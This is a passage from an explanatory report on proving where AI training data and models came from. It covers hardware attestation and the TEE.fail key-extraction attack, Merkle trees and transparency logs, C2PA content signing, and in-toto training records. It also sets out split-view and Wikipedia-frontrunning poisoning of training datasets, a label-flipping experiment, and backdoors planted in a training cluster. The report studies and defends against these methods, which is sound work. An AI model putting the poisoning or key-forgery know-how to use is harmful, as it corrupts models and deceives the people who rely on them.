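Such bugs are common in AI software. Many models come as "pickle" files, a Python format that can contain code that runs when a program loads the file. Trail of Bits found pickle files throughout WhatsApp's model servers, though it rated this as informational. An attacker who gets code running inside the TEE this way can change the output, and the measurement taken at launch will not show it.

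EVOLVE, the system by Chantasantitam and colleagues, routes a program's memory writes through a monitor and is meant to show which part of the program produced an output. Their main example is a provider that keeps several models in one virtual machine and selects one for each request. A customer who pays for the large model wants evidence that a smaller one did not answer. An ordinary attestation cannot provide that evidence because it covers the whole virtual machine, including all the models.

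In EVOLVE, the monitor authorises one operation per request, and only that operation may write to the output area. The monitor keeps four flags, which record whether the operation started, whether it finished, whether all memory writes followed the rules, and whether all indirect function calls did. The program works out the destination of an indirect call while running, so attackers often try to hijack these calls. A verifier should accept the result only if all four flags equal 1 in the signed report. The developers proved mathematically that the monitor's basic checks meet their specifications, but did not prove this for the whole monitor.

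The average slowdown was 1.07 times for decision trees and 2.13 times for small neural networks, but one network took 3.73 times as long per request. Each monitored write adds about half a microsecond, so the slowdown is greatest for models that do little arithmetic between writes. No request took more than two milliseconds longer.

EVOLVE cannot yet monitor a modern language model. It does not track memory writes on a GPU, and the drivers that connect a GPU securely need an operating-system kernel, which EVOLVE does not support. It also excludes side channels and physical attacks. Even within its scope, the flags record which code wrote the output, not whether the output is correct. If a bug makes the authorised operation write a wrong answer, all four flags can still be 1 because the write came from permitted code.

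### Physical attacks on the signing key

All these defences rely on the hardware's signature. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack that can forge it. According to The Hacker News (2025), they built a device from off-the-shelf parts for under $1,000. The device sits inside a server and records all traffic to and from DDR5 memory, the current standard for servers.

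The processor encrypts this traffic, but the same data at the same address always encrypts to the same ciphertext. An attacker can therefore build a dictionary that translates ciphertext back into data when a value can take only a few forms. *TEE.fail* (2025) describes this method and lists Intel's fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable chips and Xeon 6 as affected. Two earlier attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked only on machines with older DDR4 memory.

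The device only reads memory, but it can read the keys that sign attestations. With such a key, an attacker can sign a report containing any measurement and any nonce. The verifier would find a valid signature, the expected program and recent firmware, even if the program was running on an ordinary computer with no protection. SecurityWeek reports that an attacker can also use stolen attestation keys to compromise Nvidia's confidential computing for GPUs.

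AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) acknowledges that the attack succeeded, but AMD plans no mitigation because it considers physical attacks out of scope for SEV-SNP. Customers therefore have to control physical access to the machines.

Meta also concedes that its Nvidia H100 GPUs do not encrypt their memory, and that data can travel unencrypted between GPUs. To protect the links between GPUs, it relies partly on their speed and on the fact that nobody sells equipment to tap them. TEE.fail gives reason to doubt that this protection will last, because its device was built from parts that anyone can buy.

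The WhatsApp audit, which finished before TEE.fail appeared, had already identified the risk from a single stolen key. As long as phones accepted any genuine AMD processor, an attacker could have bought a server, extracted its key and impersonated Meta. Hess and colleagues recommended that Meta document each processor's chain of custody, confirm that every accepted processor is in one of its own production servers, and fit the servers with tamper-evident protection. Meta has since published the identities of its authorised machines in external logs, which helps against a key stolen from somebody else's server but not against an insider who attacks one of Meta's own. A user who worries about Meta itself would have to rely on Meta's custody records, so the auditors want third parties to be able to verify the physical protections in the longer term.

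## How can one show that a dataset has not changed?

The hospitals' scans are outside any TEE most of the time. They are stored on archive servers, sent across networks and kept on the cloud provider's disks, and months may pass between a radiologist labeling a scan and a program training on it. Nobody can guarantee that the data won't change along the way, but if somebody recorded a cryptographic hash at the start, a change can be detected afterwards.

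### From one hash to a tree of hashes

A single hash of the whole dataset doesn't show where a change is, and nobody can check it without all the data. Suppose an auditor wants to confirm that a particular scan was in the pool of 1,048,576. With a single hash, she would need every scan from all three hospitals, which don't want to show them to anyone.

A *Merkle tree*, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, avoids this. The hospitals hash each record (a scan with its label), join the hashes in pairs and hash each pair. That leaves half as many hashes, and they repeat the step until only one, the *root*, remains. *PrivaDE* (2025), a design for data marketplaces, gives a formal definition. Write *H* for the hash function. The record *x*ᵢ at position *i* has the leaf hash

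*ℓ*ᵢ = *H*(leaf, *i*, *x*ᵢ),

and each hash further up has the form

*v* = *H*(node, *a*, *b*),

where *a* and *b* are the two hashes below it. The fixed words "leaf" and "node" stop anyone from passing off a hash higher in the tree as a record. Because each leaf includes its position, swapping two records also changes the root.

Since 1,048,576 is 2²⁰, the hospitals reach the root after 20 rounds. To show that record 1 belongs to the dataset, they give the auditor that record and 20 other hashes. She hashes the record and combines the result with the hash of record 2. She combines that with the hash covering records 3 and 4, then with the one covering records 5 to 8, and so on up to the twentieth hash, which covers the second half of the pool. If she ends up with the published root, the record belongs to the dataset. A SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes long, so the 20 hashes total 640 bytes, and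 a dataset twice the size would need only one more hash.

Suppose somebody changes the label of record 1 from "pneumonia" to "clear". Its leaf hash changes, and so do the 20 hashes above it, including the root. The other 2,097,130 hashes in the tree stay the same. Anyone who has kept the old tree can find the altered record in 20 steps by starting at the root and following the hashes that differ.

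A proof about record 1 doesn't show whether somebody has altered record 2. *VeriX-Anon* (2026), a scheme for checking outsourced anonymisation, also distinguishes between proving that one record belongs and re-verifying a whole tree. A program that will train on every record has to hash them all and recompute the root. An ordinary processor core can hash a few hundred megabytes a second, so a terabyte of scans takes about an hour.

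Hashes can also leak a little information. Someone who already has a patient's scan could hash it with each of the two possible labels and learn which label was recorded by seeing which result matches the leaf. The remedy is to hash a random number along with the data, as *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) does in its scheme for valuing language model training text.

### Getting the right root

A root is useful only to someone who knows it is the right one. If a download page lists both a dataset and its root, an intruder who can replace one can usually replace the other. In *File checksums*, jwkirchenbauer asked for hashes to check the download of a large dataset, and an employee of the hosting site Hugging Face replied that its storage names each large file by its SHA-256 hash. Comparing a download with that hash is enough to detect a broken download, but it would not detect tampering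 by an intruder who could change both the stored file and the name users look up.

If the publisher signs the root, the verifier can accept the root from any source, because the signature wouldn't match a changed root. The verifier still has to get the publisher's public key from a source that the intruder doesn't control, but the same key works for every dataset the publisher signs. The signature should also cover the dataset's name, because otherwise somebody could present hospital A's signed test set as the hospital's training set. *MerkleSpeech* (2026), a scheme for recorded speech, signs the root together with an identifier for the recording, the settings used and details of the issuer.

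A dishonest publisher can still sign two roots, giving an auditor a clean dataset and a customer a poisoned one, each with a valid signature. Neither the auditor nor the customer would notice. A public log that nobody can rewrite unnoticed defends against this. Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues propose such a ledger for code, and web browsers already rely on such logs, called Certificate Transparency, for website certificates.

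The log's operator arranges the entries as the leaves of another Merkle tree, and regularly signs its root and the number of entries. The customer accepts a dataset only with a proof that its root is in the log. The operator can also prove to anyone who kept an earlier log root that all the old entries are still there in the same order. To deceive the customer, the publisher would have to enter the poisoned dataset's root in the log, where the auditor can see it. An operator colluding with the publisher could show different logs to different people, but anyone who compared the signed log roots would have evidence of the fraud. These protections work only if people compare the roots and watch the log for entries that should not be there.

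It also matters when the record is made. *OVIG* (2026), a protocol for checking outsourced training, puts the roots of the dataset and the starting model on a public blockchain before training begins, and the data itself is stored elsewhere. The trainer can't swap in a better-looking dataset afterwards without contradicting the record.

### Old versions, stolen keys and late swaps

The rollback attack on encrypted disks also works on signed datasets, because last month's signature is still valid for last month's dataset. A version number and an expiry date in the signed statement help if the verifier stores the highest version number it has received. A new verifier has no stored number, so it has to look up the latest entry in a log.

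People also keep old versions on purpose. Cesarano and Monperrus describe DVC and lakeFS, tools that pin a training run to a fixed snapshot of a dataset so that the run can be repeated even if the dataset changes. A pinned run will keep using its snapshot after the publisher has found something wrong with it. LAION-5B, a list of 5.8 billion links to images on the web, is a large-scale example. Its publisher, LAION (2024), withdrew the list in December 2023, when researchers at Stanford reported that it contained links to suspected child sexual abuse images. Eight months later LAION released a version without 2,236 suspect links and urged everyone to stop using the old one, but a copy of the old list still matches its original hashes.

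Key theft is worse, because the thief can sign anything in the owner's name. Keeping the key in a hardware device makes it hard to copy, but an intruder who controls the attached computer may still be able to sign things with it. If verifiers require signatures to be logged, the owner can at least discover those she did not make. She then has to revoke the key, and verifiers need to know which signatures came before the theft. They can judge this from an entry's position in an append-only log, which is much harder to fake than a date inside the signed statement, where the thief can write any date.

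The host can also substitute another file after the check if a program confirms a file's hash and then reopens the file to train on it. Training programs usually go through the data several times, so the host gets several chances. To prevent this, the program should copy each record into protected memory, hash that copy and train on it. A million scans may be too large to keep there, but their leaf hashes take up only about 34 megabytes. The program can check those hashes against the root once, keep them inside the TEE, and compare each record's hash with the stored one every time it reads the record.

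### Links whose content changes

Many image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions. Users download the pictures themselves, because storing and distributing them would be expensive and could violate copyright or privacy. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) showed in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that an outsider can easily exploit this. When a web domain's owner stops paying for it, the domain expires and anyone can buy it. The new owner can then replace the picture at a listed address. Carlini and colleagues call this *split-view poisoning*, because the dataset's compilers and its later users see different pictures.

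In ten popular datasets, between 0.29% and 6.48% of the images were on expired domains. For $60 a year at 2023 prices, an attacker could have bought control of at least 0.01% of the images in any of the ten, which is about 40,000 images for LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million. Even a new list is exposed, because compiling one takes long enough for domains to expire. On the day COYO-700M was released, an attacker with $1,000 could have bought control of 0.1% of it.

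To test whether people still download old lists, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains per dataset and logged the requests, answering each with a "not found" error. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. To estimate the damage, they replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of it, and trained an image-recognition model on the result. The captions are fixed in the list, so they chose images on purchasable domains whose captions already suited the attack. The attack succeeded in 60% of attempts to have a chosen picture misclassified and in over 90% of attempts to make a safety filter flag a chosen picture as indecent.

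They found no sign that anyone had done this in practice. One domain in CC3M, an older list of 3.3 million images, fitted the pattern, but its new owner was serving advertisements.

A dataset's compilers can stop the attack by publishing each picture's SHA-256 hash in the list, so that the downloading software discards any picture that doesn't match. But the software also discards pictures that a website has merely resized or saved in another format. Carlini and colleagues had kept the original CC3M images from 2018, and in 2023 they downloaded the listed images again. Of the 2.9 million still online, only 1.1 million matched. The check would have rejected the other 62%, nearly all of them presumably harmless, and left a third of the original dataset.

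*Perceptual hashes*, which stay the same when a picture changes only slightly, would save most of these. COYO-700M includes them, and *MerkleSpeech* builds its tree from similar fingerprints of short stretches of speech. But an attacker can craft a poisoned picture with the same perceptual hash as the original, so Carlini and colleagues don't consider them a real defence. A publisher who wants protection against deliberate tampering has to accept the losses or host the files.

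Carlini and colleagues report that six of the ten datasets have since added SHA-256 hashes, but that three large datasets released after the first version of their paper had none. LAION itself mentions MD5 and SHA-1 hashes instead. Since 2004, researchers have known how to construct two different files with the same MD5 hash. Somebody who buys a domain after the hashes are published can't use this method, because they would have to match an existing hash. But somebody who owned the picture from the start could use it to prepare a harmless and a poisoned version together. LAION also computed its hashes in early 2023, from links collected in web crawls up to September 2022, so if somebody replaced a picture between the crawl and the hashing, the published hash matches the replacement.

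Publishing hashes does little if nobody checks them. Two of the older datasets, PubFig and FaceScrub, already came with hashes, but among the six most popular download scripts for each, Carlini and colleagues found only one that checked them. They added a checking option to img2dataset, the tool behind about three-quarters of the requests to their domains. According to PyPI's *img2dataset* page, this option is off by default, and the example uses MD5. The tool also shrinks every picture by default before saving it, so the saved files no longer match the published hashes. A developer therefore has to run the check during the download, then compute a new root for the files the model will train on.

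### An edit timed to the snapshot

Hashes do not stop the second attack in the paper, which Carlini and colleagues call *frontrunning*. Wikipedia forbids crawlers and instead offers periodic snapshots of the whole encyclopaedia, which many developers use as training text. Volunteers usually revert vandalism within minutes, but if the snapshot program copies an article before they do, the malicious text stays in that snapshot permanently.

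The attacker has to know when the program will reach a given article. At the time of the study, it started on the 1st and 20th of each month and worked through the articles in numerical order at a steady pace. Let *t*₀ be the moment a snapshot starts and *t*ᵢ the moment it reaches article *i*, and write *s*₀ and *s*ᵢ for the same moments in the previous snapshot. Then

*t*ᵢ ≈ *t*₀ + (*s*ᵢ − *s*₀).

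The edit history shows which edits made it into the previous snapshot, so an attacker can estimate *s*ᵢ to within about half an hour. Predicting the next snapshot adds about another half-hour of error. Since roughly 32% of reverted edits last longer than an hour, many well-timed edits would survive until the snapshot. Carlini and colleagues estimate that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English articles. For the other languages they studied, the median was 8.2% and the highest figure was 25.3%. They didn't edit any articles themselves, and they concede that Wikipedia would probably block an attacker long before these totals were reached, but an attacker may need only a few articles.

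A hash of the snapshot covers any malicious text that was present when the program took the copy, so defences have to act before the snapshot is hashed. If Wikipedia copied its articles in random order over 24 hours, an attacker whose edits last only two and a half hours, the average time to detect vandalism, would miss the copying of 89.5% of the articles. Wikipedia could also delay each snapshot by a day and apply the reverts that trusted moderators make in the meantime. A one-day delay would catch 90% of vandalism, compared with 50% for a five-minute delay. Neither measure would stop an edit that looks correct to human moderators.

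Carlini and colleagues informed Wikimedia, the foundation that runs Wikipedia. In January 2026 the foundation cut the snapshots to one a month and introduced a new export system, according to *Publish Dumps 2* (2026), an entry on its public task tracker, Wikimedia Phabricator. The entry cites stability and does not mention poisoning. The file with the current articles still comes from the old system. Monthly snapshots give an attacker fewer chances, but a successful edit stays in the newest copy for longer.

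### A training pipeline that checks the root first

*Poisoned Acoustics* (Dahme, 2025) builds a Merkle tree into a training pipeline. Dahme first demonstrates the kind of attack the pipeline has to stop, using about 9,600 recordings of vehicles at junctions in Melbourne. Cars make up 84% of the recordings and trucks under 3%. Dahme relabelled 48 trucks as cars and trained a small neural network on the altered data. Over three runs, the network classified an average of 95.7% of the test trucks as cars, yet its overall accuracy was 87.6%, the same as without the attack. Trucks are so rare that misclassifying all of them lowers overall accuracy by about three percentage points at most.

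The experiment is small and the paper is somewhat careless. The training set had only about 182 trucks, so 48 relabelled trucks were about a quarter of the total. At the highest poisoning rate, the results list 192 relabelled trucks, more than the training set contained.

In Dahme's pipeline, each stage signs its output and the next stage checks the signature. Once the software has converted the recordings to spectrograms (pictures of their frequencies over time), it computes a leaf for each record:

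*ℓ*ᵢ = SHA-256(identifier, label, hash of recording, hash of spectrogram).

The pipeline signs the root using a 2024 standard designed to withstand quantum computers, which may one day be able to forge today's common signatures. Before loading any data, the training program recomputes the root and stops if it differs from the signed one. Dahme also suggests publishing the root in an append-only log, using git (the usual tool for tracking versions of code), Certificate Transparency or a blockchain. Git is the weakest of these, since a repository's owner can rewrite its history unless other people keep copies.

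The pipeline would detect edits made to the label file after the labelling stage has signed it. Dahme also claims that it eliminates the trust that the attacks exploit. But his list of attackers includes a compromised labelling contractor, who would sign the false labels, and the tree would then preserve them. He also calls cryptographic measures the only reliable defence, even though his own comparison of controls lists measuring accuracy separately for each type of vehicle, which is much cheaper and catches relabelled trucks.

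### How developers sign models and datasets

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has pointed out that public hubs such as Kaggle and Hugging Face give no indication that an uploaded model matches what its developers intended during training. The foundation published a signing format in June 2025. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a manifest that lists every file with its hash, and one signature that covers the whole manifest. The files can include weights, configuration and datasets. The signature is a separate file, so publishers don't have to repackage anything.

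The manifest lists files rather than records. If the hospitals packed their scans into 100 archives, a mismatch would show only which archive had changed, not which scan. To prove that a single scan belongs to the dataset, they would have to hand over its whole archive, including about 10,000 other patients' scans. A Merkle tree over the records would therefore still be worth building, and the manifest could include its root as one more file.

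Publishers can sign a dataset with their own keys and certificates or use Sigstore, a service that spares them from managing keys. The signer logs in with an existing account, Sigstore certifies a temporary key for that account, and a public log records the signature. There is then no long-lived key to steal, but an attacker could still take over the account. Anyone checking the signature has to specify which account should have signed, so they need to learn that from a source they trust.

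HiddenLayer, a security company that helped write the specification, reports that Kaggle and Nvidia's model catalogue are adopting it. Work on datasets has lagged behind work on models. In April 2025, Google (2025) still described signing datasets as a future goal, and a talk at SciPy (2025), a scientific computing conference, presented a single manifest for models and datasets as an extension of the project. Maruseac and colleagues hope to add details such as the sources of a model's training data.

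A signature on bad data remains valid for as long as verifiers trust the key, and publishing a corrected version doesn't invalidate it. For hospital B's flipped labels, a Merkle tree built at the radiologists' sign-off would be more useful than a single hash. The hospital could compare it with a tree of the signed export to find exactly which records had changed, and a radiologist could then review just those scans. The comparison would miss a label that was already wrong at sign-off, because it would be the same in both trees.

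## How can one show that data came from the source it names?

A Merkle tree built when the radiologists sign off on their labels does not cover anything that happened earlier. Somebody could have replaced a scan on its way from the X-ray machine to the archive, or hospital B could have bought it from a private clinic. Ruling this out requires evidence that starts where the data first becomes digital and identifies the person or device that produced it.

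### Signing at capture

Suppose each X-ray machine keeps a private key in a protected chip, and the manufacturer certifies the matching public key. When the machine takes a scan, it hashes the image, adds the time, its serial number and the exposure settings, and signs all of this before the scan leaves the machine. If someone alters the scan on the hospital's network, the signature no longer matches. A scan that hospital B bought would carry the signature of the clinic's machine or no signature.

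News photography already has a system like this. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies, publishes an open standard for recording where a picture, video or sound file came from. C2PA revises the standard often. Its *Content Credentials* (2026) is version 2.3, from January, and version 2.4 followed in April. The basic structure is the one in the May 2025 edition. Individual statements about a file, such as which camera took the picture and when, are called *assertions*. One of them contains a hash of the picture. The camera puts the hashes of all the assertions into a *claim* and signs it. The assertions, claim and signature together form a *manifest*, which is usually stored inside the picture file.

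If an editor later crops the picture, the editing software records the crop and a hash of the new version in a second manifest, and signs it with a different key. The second manifest includes a hash of the first, so nobody can rewrite the earlier history without detection. A verifier then checks that:

1. the picture matches the hash in the newest manifest;
2. the assertions match the claim, and the signature fits the claim;
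3. the signer's certificate leads back to an authority that the verifier trusts;
4. the certificate was valid at the time of signing, and nobody has revoked it.

A camera's owner can reset its clock, so a verifier should not rely on it for the time of signing. An outside authority can sign the manifest's hash together with the current time, and this *trusted timestamp* shows that the signature already existed then. Canon (2026) includes timestamps, certificates and history checks in a system for news organisations. It began rolling out the system in May for two of its cameras.

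The third check is difficult in practice because camera makers and C2PA do not share one list of trusted authorities. In mid-2026, Canon, Nikon and Leica were outside C2PA's conformance programme, so a tool that accepts only C2PA's list may reject genuine photographs from their cameras. Sony gives its customers C2PA certificates that can sign any file, so to show that a Sony camera took a picture, a verifier also needs Sony's proprietary signature, which only Sony's service can check.

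Credentials are also easily lost. Many websites strip them when compressing uploads, and screenshots don't include them, so a missing manifest is no evidence of forgery. Shrinking images with img2dataset also removes them, so developers who do this have to check manifests during the download, as they do with hashes.

### The Nikon Z6III

Nikon introduced C2PA signing on 27 August 2025 in a firmware update for its Z6III camera, mainly for media organisations and creators who need their pictures to be trusted. According to *New Setup Menu Item*, a page of the camera's manual, an outside vendor issues the certificates, and the photographer loads one into the camera through Nikon's cloud service.

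Within days, a Z6III owner named Adam Horshack had made his camera sign a picture it had not taken. The camera's multiple exposure mode combines a new exposure with an image already on the memory card, and it signed the result even if the stored image had no signature. Horshack first used an image from a second Z6III that had no certificate. Then, as he explains in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice informing users that all C2PA certificates*, he wrote software to convert any digital picture into Nikon's raw format. He used it on an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an airliner, and the camera signed that too. The signature was genuine and passed C2PA's checks, and he had not needed to break any cryptography.

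Nikon's notices do not describe the flaw. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) quotes an email in which Nikon told users of the service that it had confirmed "a technical issue" on 4 September, eight days after the launch. Nikon said it had suspended the service and would invalidate every certificate issued up to then. It warned customers that the credentials on their existing photographs "cannot be used as proof of provenance". Honest photographers therefore lost their evidence too, because a verifier could not tell their signatures from Horshack's.

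The revocation did not take effect everywhere. A camera's certificate stops working only when the camera next connects to Nikon's cloud, so a camera that stays offline can go on signing. Verifiers could still catch this by looking up revoked certificates, but the available checking tools did not do so by default and continued to accept the pug picture. When Horshack switched the check on, the picture failed. PetaPixel reports that he asked the maintainers of one open-source tool to make the check the default, a change Nikon could not make itself.

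Phones have a similar weakness. In August 2026, the security researcher David Buchanan showed that an attacker who takes over an Android phone's operating system can make the phone's security hardware sign any picture, even though the signing key never leaves that hardware. Google accepted the finding but declined to fix it, because it would have had to redesign too much of the operating system.

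### False scenes and false signals

Even a flawless camera would sign a photograph of a screen, because the signature covers what the sensor recorded, and a good monitor can send the sensor nearly the same light as a real scene. Sony's cameras can also record depth, which helps detect a screen because screens are flat, but doesn't help detect a scene staged with actors.

Other sensors have the same problem. In 2017, researchers at the University of Michigan and the University of South Carolina played sound from a $5 speaker to a Fitbit, a wristband that counts steps. The sound shook the motion sensor, and the wristband counted thousands of steps that nobody had taken. A signing chip in the wristband would have signed the false count. Hospitals X-ray plastic test objects, called phantoms, to calibrate their machines. A signed image of a phantom would pass the same checks as a signed image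 of a patient.

The usual defence is to compare several sensors, so that an attacker has to fool all of them consistently. For example, thousands of steps recorded with a resting pulse and no change of location look suspicious. This makes forgery harder, but signing each sensor's readings adds only confidence about which device sent them.

### Web pages: why a TLS connection leaves no proof

AI developers take much of their data from websites, and few websites sign their pages. Suppose a supplier offers the hospitals 1,000 treatment guidelines that it says it downloaded from the medical society's site. During the download, the supplier had good evidence that the pages came from that site. Sites whose addresses begin with "https" use an encryption protocol called TLS. The site first uses a certificate to prove that it controls the domain name. The site and the browser then agree on secret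 keys, and the site adds a keyed checksum to everything it sends. If anyone alters a page on the way, the checksum fails.

The browser has the same keys as the site, so it can compute a valid checksum for any text. The supplier could write its own guidelines and produce a recording of a connection in which the medical society appears to send them. A buyer who sees only the recording cannot tell it from a genuine one.

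Town Crier, a 2016 system that supplies web data to programs on a blockchain, uses a TEE to show which site the data came from. A program inside Intel's SGX opens the TLS connection itself. The host computer passes along the encrypted traffic but never has the keys, so it cannot forge a reply. The program checks the site's certificate, extracts the requested data and signs it with a key that the attestation ties to that program. Here the attestation does help show where the data came from, because the attested program fetched it and the site's certificate identified the sender. But the buyer has to trust the hardware, since someone with a stolen attestation key could sign web pages that never existed.

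*DECO* (2019) needs neither trusted hardware nor any cooperation from the website. The supplier and the hospital act together as one browser. Write *k* for the key that produces the checksums. The website has all of *k*, but the supplier gets only a share *k*ₚ and the hospital only a share *k*ᵥ, where

*k* = *k*ₚ + *k*ᵥ.

Neither the supplier nor the hospital can compute a checksum alone. To send a request, they use two-party computation, which lets them calculate a result from their secrets without showing them to each other. On the website's side, this is an ordinary TLS connection. When the encrypted reply arrives, the supplier commits to it before the hospital reveals *k*ᵥ. The supplier then has the whole key but can no longer change the reply.

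The supplier may then show the hospital the page or keep it private. To keep it private, the supplier uses a zero-knowledge proof, a way to prove that a statement about the page is true without revealing anything else. For example, the supplier could prove that a guideline dates from this year without showing the text before the hospital has paid for it.

In the slowest application that DECO's developers tested, the whole exchange took about 14 seconds on a local network and 18 seconds over a long-distance connection. The zero-knowledge proof, which keeps data private, accounted for 13 seconds of that time. The developers report that a similar task takes less than 0.6 seconds in Town Crier.

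With DECO, the hospital has to take part while the supplier is downloading. TLSNotary, an open-source project, lets a *notary* stand in for later buyers. The notary holds the second share of the key, does not see the text of the page, and signs a statement about the session that the supplier can show to anyone. The project's documentation has put the user's upload at about 25 megabytes per session, plus 10 megabytes for each kilobyte of the request and 40 kilobytes for each kilobyte of the reply. A one-kilobyte request for a 100-kilobyte page would therefore take 39 megabytes. At that size, the 1,000 guidelines would require uploading 39 gigabytes, which is feasible, but a crawl of a billion pages would require 39 petabytes.

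A notary and a supplier who collude have both shares of the key, so they can forge proof that any site sent any text. To guard against this, the hospitals could run the notary themselves or require signatures from several independent notaries. None of the three systems can authenticate a page that somebody downloaded before setting the system up, so they don't help with the web archives that developers already have.

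All three also authenticate only a domain name, so they don't show who wrote the text. If the medical society's site has a public forum, the supplier can post a comment there and then correctly prove that it came from the society's domain. The attack that Carlini and colleagues described would also succeed, because whoever buys an expired domain can get a valid certificate for it, and a TLS proof would then authenticate the poisoned picture.

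### Who contributed the data?

C2PA's basic signature comes from the maker of the camera or software and does not show who used it. Creator Assertions' *Identity Assertion* (2024) specifies a statement that people or organisations can add to the manifest to prove that they control a digital identity and to describe their role in making the file.

The hospitals could apply the same idea to labels. If each radiologist signed their labels with a personal key, the bribed technician at hospital B could not have changed 2,048 labels without invalidating their signatures. If a radiologist proved careless or corrupt, the hospital could find everything that person had signed and have a colleague read those scans again.

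Identity checks matter more when the labellers are strangers whom a developer hires online. Developers often give each item to several people and take the majority's answer, which works only if they really are several people. Suppose a labelling service has 100 accounts and sends each scan to three of them at random. A saboteur with one account can never outvote the other two. If the saboteur secretly runs 10 of the accounts, at least two of the three will be the saboteur's for

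(45 × 90 + 120) / 161,700 ≈ 2.6%

of the scans. Here 161,700 is the number of ways to choose three accounts from 100, and the numerator counts the choices that include two or three of the saboteur's. In the hospitals' pool, that would be about 27,000 labels. With 30 accounts the share rises to 21%. Checking identity documents, so that each person gets only one account, removes this attack unless the saboteur can recruit accomplices or buy other people's accounts.

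The documents do not show who did the work. A verified labeller can lend the account to someone else or paste in answers from an AI model. Identity records also endanger some contributors. A photographer working under a dictatorship may not want their name or their camera's serial number in every file.

### Honest sources that are wrong

Proof of origin lets the hospitals question the source, hold it responsible if necessary, and consider its past record. According to C2PA (2025), its credentials show only whether provenance information is well formed, not whether it is "true", and the history may be incomplete.

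In March 2024 BBC Verify, the broadcaster's fact-checking team, launched a tool that used Content Credentials to show where its news material came from. Outside analysts found that somebody had dubbed recycled gunfire sounds over one of the featured videos, which was about gang violence in Haiti. The BBC published a correction and muted the passage. The credentials had correctly identified the BBC as the video's source, but the BBC had been mistaken about the sound.

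A similar mistake could happen in hospital A without anyone acting in bad faith. A radiographer picks the wrong name from the day's list, and the X-ray machine signs one patient's scan under another patient's name. The radiologist looks up that name, finds a recent diagnosis of pneumonia, interprets a faint shadow as the infection and signs the label. Both signatures are valid. To find the error, somebody would have to compare the scan with the patient's earlier ones, or ask the patient.

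## How can one show which data produced a model?

Suppose the hospitals have fixed their pool of scans with a signed Merkle root, and the cloud provider sends back a file of weights. Nobody can tell from the weights which scans were used. The provider could have skipped hospital C's scans to save time, added images of its own, or returned a model it already had. A basic attestation identifies the training program but not the data it read, so the hospitals need further evidence that links the weights to the Merkle root.

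### Why retraining and comparing hashes does not work

Software developers solved a similar problem with reproducible builds. Anyone who compiles the same source code with the same tools should get the same file, bit for bit. If the hashes of two builds differ, somebody may have tampered with one of them.

Repeating a training run rarely produces the same file. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions matters. In the common 32-bit number format, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, because the format can't represent 100,000,001 and rounds it to 100,000,000, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. A GPU splits a long sum into parts and may add them in a different order each time. The differences are tiny, but they can grow over millions of training steps because each step starts from the weights the previous one produced. Cesarano and Monperrus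 point out that a new driver or a different base image can also change the arithmetic.

If an intruder took over the provider's training cluster and planted a backdoor, the hospitals could retrain the model on clean machines and compare hashes. But the hashes would differ even without an intruder, so a mismatch would not be evidence of a backdoor. This problem has been called a verifiability gap.

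The main proposal is to divide the pipeline into repeatable and unrepeatable steps. Resizing the scans and converting the finished weights to a more compact number format give the same output every time, so the hospitals can rerun those steps and compare hashes. Only the training step then needs another kind of evidence, although it is also the step where an intruder would have most to gain.

Developers have tried four kinds of evidence for that step: signed records, hardware attestation, cryptographic proofs and partial repetition.

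### Signed records

The simplest evidence is a signed statement from whoever ran the training. Many projects use in-toto, an open framework for recording how people produce software. An in-toto record of one step is called a *link*. For the hospitals' training run, it would contain:

- the *materials*, or files that went in: the dataset, the training code and the starting weights, each with its hash;
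- the *products*, or files that came out: the trained weights and the accuracy report, each with its hash;
- the command that ran, and details of the machine and software;
- the signature of whoever ran the step.

Statements in a newer, more flexible in-toto format identify a file by its hash and attach claims about it, called a *predicate*. The project's owner can also sign a *layout*, which lists the required steps and who may sign each one. A verifier checks that the right people signed and that each step's materials match the products of the step before. If somebody swapped the dataset between cleaning and training, the hashes would not match.

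The signature identifies who vouches for the record, but a dishonest provider could train on other data and still enter the hospitals' root. The record's reliability therefore depends heavily on who writes it.

*AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) has the training platform write the training record instead of the model's developer. The developer uploads a dataset, a model and some settings, but cannot run their own code. The platform trains the model in an isolated container, hashes all the inputs and outputs, and signs a record linking them. It also produces an AI bill of materials, a machine-readable list of what went into the model. Producing the records took about 0.4 seconds whether training lasted 13 seconds or nearly four minutes.

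The restriction on code limits the platform to a few standard tasks, such as classifying images or rows of a table. Verifiers also have to trust the platform's operator, its software and its one signing key. An attacker who broke out of the container could falsify the records. Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest that a government consumer protection agency could back such a platform, and that a TEE could later reduce the trust the platform requires. They concede that valid but poisoned data would pass.

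*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes a gate that every model must pass before an organisation trains it further or deploys it. The gate checks signed claims about the model's datasets, code, software environment, settings, hardware and training logs. Each claim is tied to the model's hash, so nobody can reuse it for another file. The gate then admits the model, blocks it or puts it in quarantine.

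For example, a team might download an unsigned model in a format that can run code when opened. The gate would quarantine the model and list what is missing, and a person would decide what to do. Tan and colleagues have not yet measured how many attacks the gate would stop or how many harmless models it would hold up. They acknowledge that subtle backdoors may get through.

Cesarano and Monperrus object that in-toto moves the verifiability gap rather than closing it, because the verifier must now trust the signer instead of the file. An intruder who controls the training environment can obtain valid records for a poisoned run.

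### Hardware attestation for each step

With hardware attestation, the hospitals can rely less on whoever runs the training. Laminator can put hashes of a dataset and the model trained on it in a TEE's signed report, as it does for a model's input and output. Its developers, Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, tested this in a small experiment in *Machine Learning Property Attestations using TEEs* (2024), training an image classifier on 50,000 small pictures inside Intel's SGX. Training took 514 seconds on average, and producing the attestation took about five milliseconds. They do not report how long the same training takes outside SGX, so the total added time could be much longer than five milliseconds.

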